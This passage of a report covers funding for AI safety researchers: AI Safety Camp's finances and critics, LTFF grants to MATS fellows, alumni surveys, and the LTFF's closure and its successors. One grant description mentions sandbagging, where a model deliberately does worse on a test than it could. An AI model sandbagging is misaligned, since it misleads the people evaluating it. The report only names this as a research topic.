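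Linsefors addressed Ellen's judgement by explaining that the two organisers accepted projects independently and that most projects were in Linsefors's half of the program. Ellen pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $170,000 to the engineer whose argument Kwa dismissed. That money seems to be part of the $305,000 in the table, so the work the camp's critics trust least is also its second-largest fundraising success.

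Bushnaq, posting as "Laplace", replied to Kwa from his own experience of the camp. He had donated €5,000 to keep it running. He thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without it, and said MATS could not have replaced it for him. His camp project was in effect continuing at Apollo Research, a safety organisation where four of the six people on the interpretability team had attended a camp. He also noted that the camp had advertised only eight papers since 2018, so he did not consider two since 2022 a collapse.

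This is good evidence that the camp has mattered a great deal to some people, but Bushnaq's case is far from typical, because Arb considered him the most impactful of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. His edition also had many established mentors, as he said himself, and later editions did not. However, he looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those from his own year.

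Marius Hobbhahn, another alumnus of that edition, took a middle position. He had learned less from the camp than from MATS, but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. His guess is plausible, since Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and MATS spends $40,800 on each additional fellow, 14 to 68 times as much. Peter Barnett, who attended in 2021, also thought the camp was good on balance, but feared that some of Ellen's advocacy projects would make AI safety researchers look careless or uninformed.

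The policy project that later raised $594,000 is one counterexample to Habryka's pessimism about the newer format. It came from the eighth edition, in 2023, which is probably the one Habryka assessed. A single success among many weak projects is compatible with Habryka's view, but it is also what the organisers say they are aiming for. For applicants, the dispute mostly means that a place at the camp isn't a credential in the way a place at MATS might be, so a funder will want to see what they did there.

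### The camp's finances and the 12th edition

The camp's organisers have rarely known a year ahead whether they could run it. The camp received $85,000 from the LTFF in 2021, but by 2024 Ellen and Linsefors were running the ninth edition, with 130 participants, as volunteers. Donations then kept the camp going, and Ellen reported on Manifund that the organisers had raised enough for back pay and the tenth edition's salaries. That edition received $103,000: $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in Speculation Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which declined to make a main grant.

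For the 11th edition, the organisers offered donors several versions of the camp. With $40,000 and some money left over from earlier camps, they could host 25 projects and pay two organisers $30,500 each. With $300,000, they could host 40 projects and pay stipends of $1,500 to leads and $1,000 to team members. When they invited project proposals, they had no money for stipends and said that any they raised would go only to participants in low-income countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later offered to match donations up to $110,000. By then, Linsefors had gone back to research. Austin Chen, a small donor, wondered whether organisers were leaving because they lacked funding, and whether funders were holding back because of a lack of organisers.

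It is unclear whether the 12th edition raised the money it needed. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000 by 6 March 2026, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund again matching each dollar. With matching, the full goal would have produced $180,000, enough to look for another organiser, while the minimum would have produced $40,000, less than a third of the $126,000 that AI Safety Camp gave as its basic operating costs. Six weeks before the deadline, the appeal had raised nothing. At least one person, Erik Leklem, contributed after that. He was a member of an 11th-edition team and was leaving a career in the US government to work on AI safety.

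The organisers also planned to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, which would answer part of the criticism. But they do not appear to have invited proposals for a 2027 edition. The previous year, the deadlines for both leads and team members had passed by early December, so another camp starting in January looks unlikely, though a later start is still possible.

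## From finishing MATS to receiving a grant

### Grants to MATS fellows

The best public record of stipends for people leaving MATS is the list of LTFF grants for May 2023 to March 2024 in the report by Zhang and colleagues. Of the 141 grants, 16 were described as funding research during or after MATS. These 16 totaled $476,726, about 9% of what the fund paid out, and the median was about $28,000. Fourteen of their descriptions specify a duration, ranging from three to six months and most often four.

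Most of these grants funded fellows to continue work they had begun at MATS. Teunis van der Weij received $30,458 for four months to study personas and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Yoav Tzfati received $62,150, also for four months, to continue a project on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge. Abhay Sheshadri's four-month grant was $15,075, about a quarter of Tzfati's. The grant descriptions don't explain the gap, though computing and living costs may account for some of it.

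Hoagy Cunningham received a grant of $35,923 to finish a paper by the end of a phase of MATS and to do research afterwards. The paper was about sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Logan Smith, whom the LTFF supported for two years, was on the same team. Researchers at Anthropic published similar work around the same time. Linchuan Zhang counted both groups' work among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, and believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. A senior figure in the field who had seen a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, thinking that only Anthropic's evidence was good enough for other researchers to build on. Zhang found that plausible but was not fully convinced.

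The true number of grants to MATS fellows is higher than 16. Thirteen grantees asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants, and some descriptions, like that of David Udell's second grant, don't mention MATS. Hannah Erlebach, Egg Syntax and Oscar Balcells probably belong in the count, because each received four months of funding in March or April 2024, which matches the timing and length of the MATS extension that spring. Adding them would bring the total to 19 grants and $597,207.

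Seven of the 16 grants on the LTFF's list date from March and April 2024, when 36 fellows were entering the extension, so the list accounts for only a minority of them. The others must have had other funding, usually from Open Philanthropy, or LTFF grants that were unpublished or made too late for the list.

Three more grants, worth $71,781 together, mention AI Safety Camp. All three paid for work on a project as part of the camp, whereas most of the MATS grants paid for continuing a project after the program had ended. Guillaume Corlouer, for example, received $6,800 to study whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn to search for solutions. An anonymous grantee received $63,242 for six months of study and research that included a camp project.

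### The fund's standards

Fellows who finished MATS in 2023 were applying for grants at a bad time. From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications, or half of those it didn't quickly reject, according to Bergal and colleagues. In the next eleven months it accepted 159 of 825, or 19.3%, and 23.7% excluding quick rejections. The fund was short of money, and its managers raised their threshold for funding several times until about September 2023, then lowered it as donations came in.

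They also became stricter about interpretability, because they thought other funders and employers now supported it well. At least five of the 16 MATS grants were for interpretability, so this change would have affected later fellows more than most applicants.

The LTFF did not publish a separate acceptance rate for MATS graduates, but in spring 2024 MATS admitted 36 of 50 applicants to its extension, and outside funding was a condition of admission. If MATS applied that condition strictly, at least 72% of the applicants found a funder, at a time when the LTFF was accepting about one application in five. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because fellows could apply to more than one funder and those with poor prospects of a grant may not have applied for the extension. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that MATS graduates did much better than the average applicant.

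The LTFF's managers knew MATS graduates well enough to compare other applicants with them. When they considered paying Gabriel Mukobi's tuition at Stanford, they compared him with "marginal MATS graduates", presumably those the fund would only just support. They judged Mukobi better than the median graduate at finding strategic directions for himself and at staying motivated. He had excellent grades, had done internships in alignment and had started Stanford's student alignment group. Some managers doubted the research he proposed, but they didn't think this mattered much for a grant meant to build skills. One point against him was that he might get less mentorship relevant to alignment than a fellow in the MATS extension.

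The comparison implies that finishing MATS did not guarantee a grant, and that some graduates were close to the fund's threshold. The managers wanted evidence that an applicant could work without direction, and a fellow who had spent ten weeks on a mentor's idea might have had little of it.

### What alumni reported in 2024

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those asked. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on making AI more capable.

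The 29% is about 21 people. Alumni who had left the field probably had less reason to reply, so the share among all alumni could well be lower. If no nonrespondents were independent researchers, the share would be 13%. Either way, independent research was common among early alumni, though less common than having a job. The 29% is close to the 33% among the spring 2024 extension fellows.

Some who had tried living on grants did not want to continue. One had been applying for safety jobs for years and wrote that short-term grants were "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another called independent research grueling and lonesome, and said the people they had met through MATS made it bearable. About 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, but 46% said they could use more introductions to collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations.

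The survey covers jobs in more detail than grants. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. A job was therefore a realistic alternative to a stipend for many alumni, even when the LTFF was funding a lot of independent research.

### The fall in outside funding

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. For 106 of these, it has broken down the answers by the respondent's most recent cohort, including whether they had received funding since MATS. Cohorts have numbers such as 6.0 and 6.1, and those ending in .1 appear to be people who stayed for the extension. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

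| Program | Funded, cohorts ending in .0 | Funded, cohorts ending in .1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (4) | 9 of 10 (90%) | No figure |
| Winter 2023–24 (5) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Summer 2024 (6) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Winter 2024–25 (7) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Summer 2025 (8) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |

The share of respondents with funding fell from about 90% in the earliest cohorts to about 20% in the latest. The groups are tiny, people chose whether to reply, and MATS counted anyone who left the funding question blank as having no funding. It is also unclear what respondents counted as funding. Even so, a drop this large needs explaining, and there are at least three possible explanations.

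Alumni of summer 2023 had had two years to find a grant, while the summer 2025 program had only just ended or was still running. The bottom row of the table is therefore almost useless for estimating how many of the 2025 fellows will eventually be funded.

The other obvious explanation is that MATS began paying for the extension itself. Among people who apparently did not stay on, the share with funding fell only from 45% to 30% between the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programs. Among those who did, it fell from 83% to 30%. In both groups, the winter participants had half a year less to find money, so time alone doesn't easily explain why the share fell so much further among those who stayed on. A fall from 10 of 12 to 6 of 20 would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times, though that figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the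 data.

The timing roughly fits. MATS's call for the winter 2024–25 program still asked for outside funding, but Open Philanthropy made its grant for extension research in October 2024. If only 30% of that winter's extension fellows had outside funding, MATS was probably paying for most of the rest. Those fellows did the same kind of work as earlier fellows on LTFF stipends, but didn't have to apply for a stipend.

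More direct hiring could plausibly also have reduced the need for grants, since safety organisations have grown, but the survey data aren't enough to tell whether it did. MATS's figures for employers look wrong, with 50% to 100% of each cohort at frontier labs and 83% to 100% at AI safety organisations. The two categories may overlap, but the frontier lab figures are hard to believe when MATS had found so few of its spring 2024 extension fellows at such companies.

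A shortage of grant money is a weaker explanation. Summer 2023 fellows were looking for funding just as the LTFF's threshold peaked, yet nine of the ten who replied had received some by 2025.

Few alumni seem to move on to another training program instead. A manual count of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships included 218 MATS fellows and alumni. Of these, 15 (6.9%) did another fellowship after MATS, compared with 11.1% of everyone in the count, and 33 had done one before. Nine people had gone directly from MATS to AI Safety Camp or the reverse. The count includes people who were still in their fellowships, so some will have done another since. But it fits with MATS being the last program for most people before a grant, a job or a PhD.

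### How much MATS contributed

The high funding rates in the early cohorts are poor evidence that MATS helped people get grants. Extension fellows needed outside money to be admitted, so nearly all of them would have had some. That requirement would produce the four out of four in the winter 2023–24 row even if MATS had no effect on anyone's chances.

The people MATS selects might have received grants anyway. Aidan Ewart received $23,159 in March 2024 for the MATS extension, to work on making language models safer with a form of adversarial training. The LTFF had already given Ewart $7,929 the previous October for part-time interpretability research. Joseph Bloom had two grants before joining MATS. In cases like these, the fund had noticed the researcher first, and MATS may have affected the size or subject of the later grant more than whether it was made.

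Mentors further complicate the comparison because they choose the fellows, endorse them for the extension and may then give them references to funders. In the 2025 survey, 21 respondents named a mentor's reference among the ways MATS had helped them, compared with 32 who named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. A reference is a benefit of the program, because few newcomers could otherwise get one from a well-known researcher. But mentors will also write their best references for people who were already strong when they arrived, so this benefit is hard to separate from the effect of selection.

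Alumni's estimates of MATS's effect are positive but vague. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8% said it had made one much better. Among those who had passed a first job interview, 8% said MATS had not helped them progress. A few thought the program had done some harm, including one who felt they didn't belong in the field and became less involved.

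The grants are somewhat better evidence about projects than about people. The LTFF paid $34,100 for Panickssery's extension work on whether language models recognise their own output. That was the kind of specific, already tested proposal that a newcomer working alone would struggle to write. MATS gave fellows a mentor, a research plan and a few months of results to put in an application, and at least some of this probably improved their chances.

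MATS could test the program's effect much better by following the people on its summer 2026 waiting list who never got a place and comparing them, two years later, with fellows whom the streams had ranked only slightly higher. The two groups would have been similar at the start, so a difference in grants or jobs would mostly be due to the program. MATS does not appear to have published a comparison like this for any cohort.

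### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

EA Funds announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) on 11 August 2026. The fund's managers had decided to stop, although it had not run out of money. The LTFF explained that donors had trusted those particular managers with their money. Passing the name to a new team would have given that team a reputation it hadn't earned.

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, gave several reasons for leaving. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but now there are large programs for technical research, policy and career changes. Parikh also did not think the field's main problem was a lack of people to evaluate applications. The fund's many small grants needed full-time attention, but Parikh thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop the deep knowledge that would make the grants better. Several managers also had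 other work that seemed more valuable to them.

Another reason was that many of the grants Parikh was most excited about, including grants to individuals such as independent researchers, were legally complicated for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs EA Funds. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had begun to avoid some applications because of the trouble they would cause. Parikh considered the charity's caution reasonable but didn't want to work within it.

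The LTFF's closure removes a funder that was unusually willing to pay for this kind of work. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an earlier appeal for donations, estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of career transitions and independent research, and described a complete replacement for the fund as unlikely. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

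The managers decided that up to three-quarters of the remaining money would go to projects they chose themselves, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and the rest to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. That fund started with about $1 million, so if all of it came from the LTFF, the managers had roughly $4 million to divide.

### Where individuals can apply now

The Transformative AI Fund is the closer replacement. It is always open to applications, and all but one of the 16 MATS grants would have been within its usual range of grant sizes, but its priorities are different. EA Funds argues that "What's scarce is organizations", and that the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and study grants but does much less to help people start organisations that can employ others. EA Funds expects a great deal of new money from people who have become rich through AI,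 and wants more organisations to exist by the time the money arrives.

A MATS graduate will therefore probably do better proposing to test an idea that could become an organisation than requesting six more months of research. The fund lists training for researchers among the things it supports, so a personal stipend isn't ruled out. EA Funds warned that responses would be slow at first and promised a report on its first grants before the end of 2026. No report seems to have appeared by early December.

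Lightcone Commons is a project of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, donors choose which evaluators to rely on, and donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much they are giving. The first funders of Lightcone Commons included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient Giving, and the first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The LTFF transferred nearly all its open applications to Lightcone Commons, where applicants gave permission.

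Individuals can apply directly to Lightcone Commons, whose *Apply for funding* page asks what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some practical details. The platform decides whether the work counts as charitable and, if it does, acts as the applicant's fiscal sponsor. Individuals applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have to find their own sponsor. Applicants in Russia and India probably can't be paid. Evaluators may also recommend people who never applied.

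The wait for a decision could be a problem for someone whose MATS stipend is about to end. Applications for the first round closed on 22 August, with decisions due two months later and further rounds about every three months. Someone who just misses a deadline could therefore wait around five months, compared with the LTFF's median response time of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. Donors can give selected people a budget for immediate grants, which would help, but an applicant can't count on getting one of these grants.

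Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the first round's grants have been decided. How many went to individual researchers, and how many of those researchers were recent MATS fellows, will be the first real indication of whether the platform can support them as the LTFF did.
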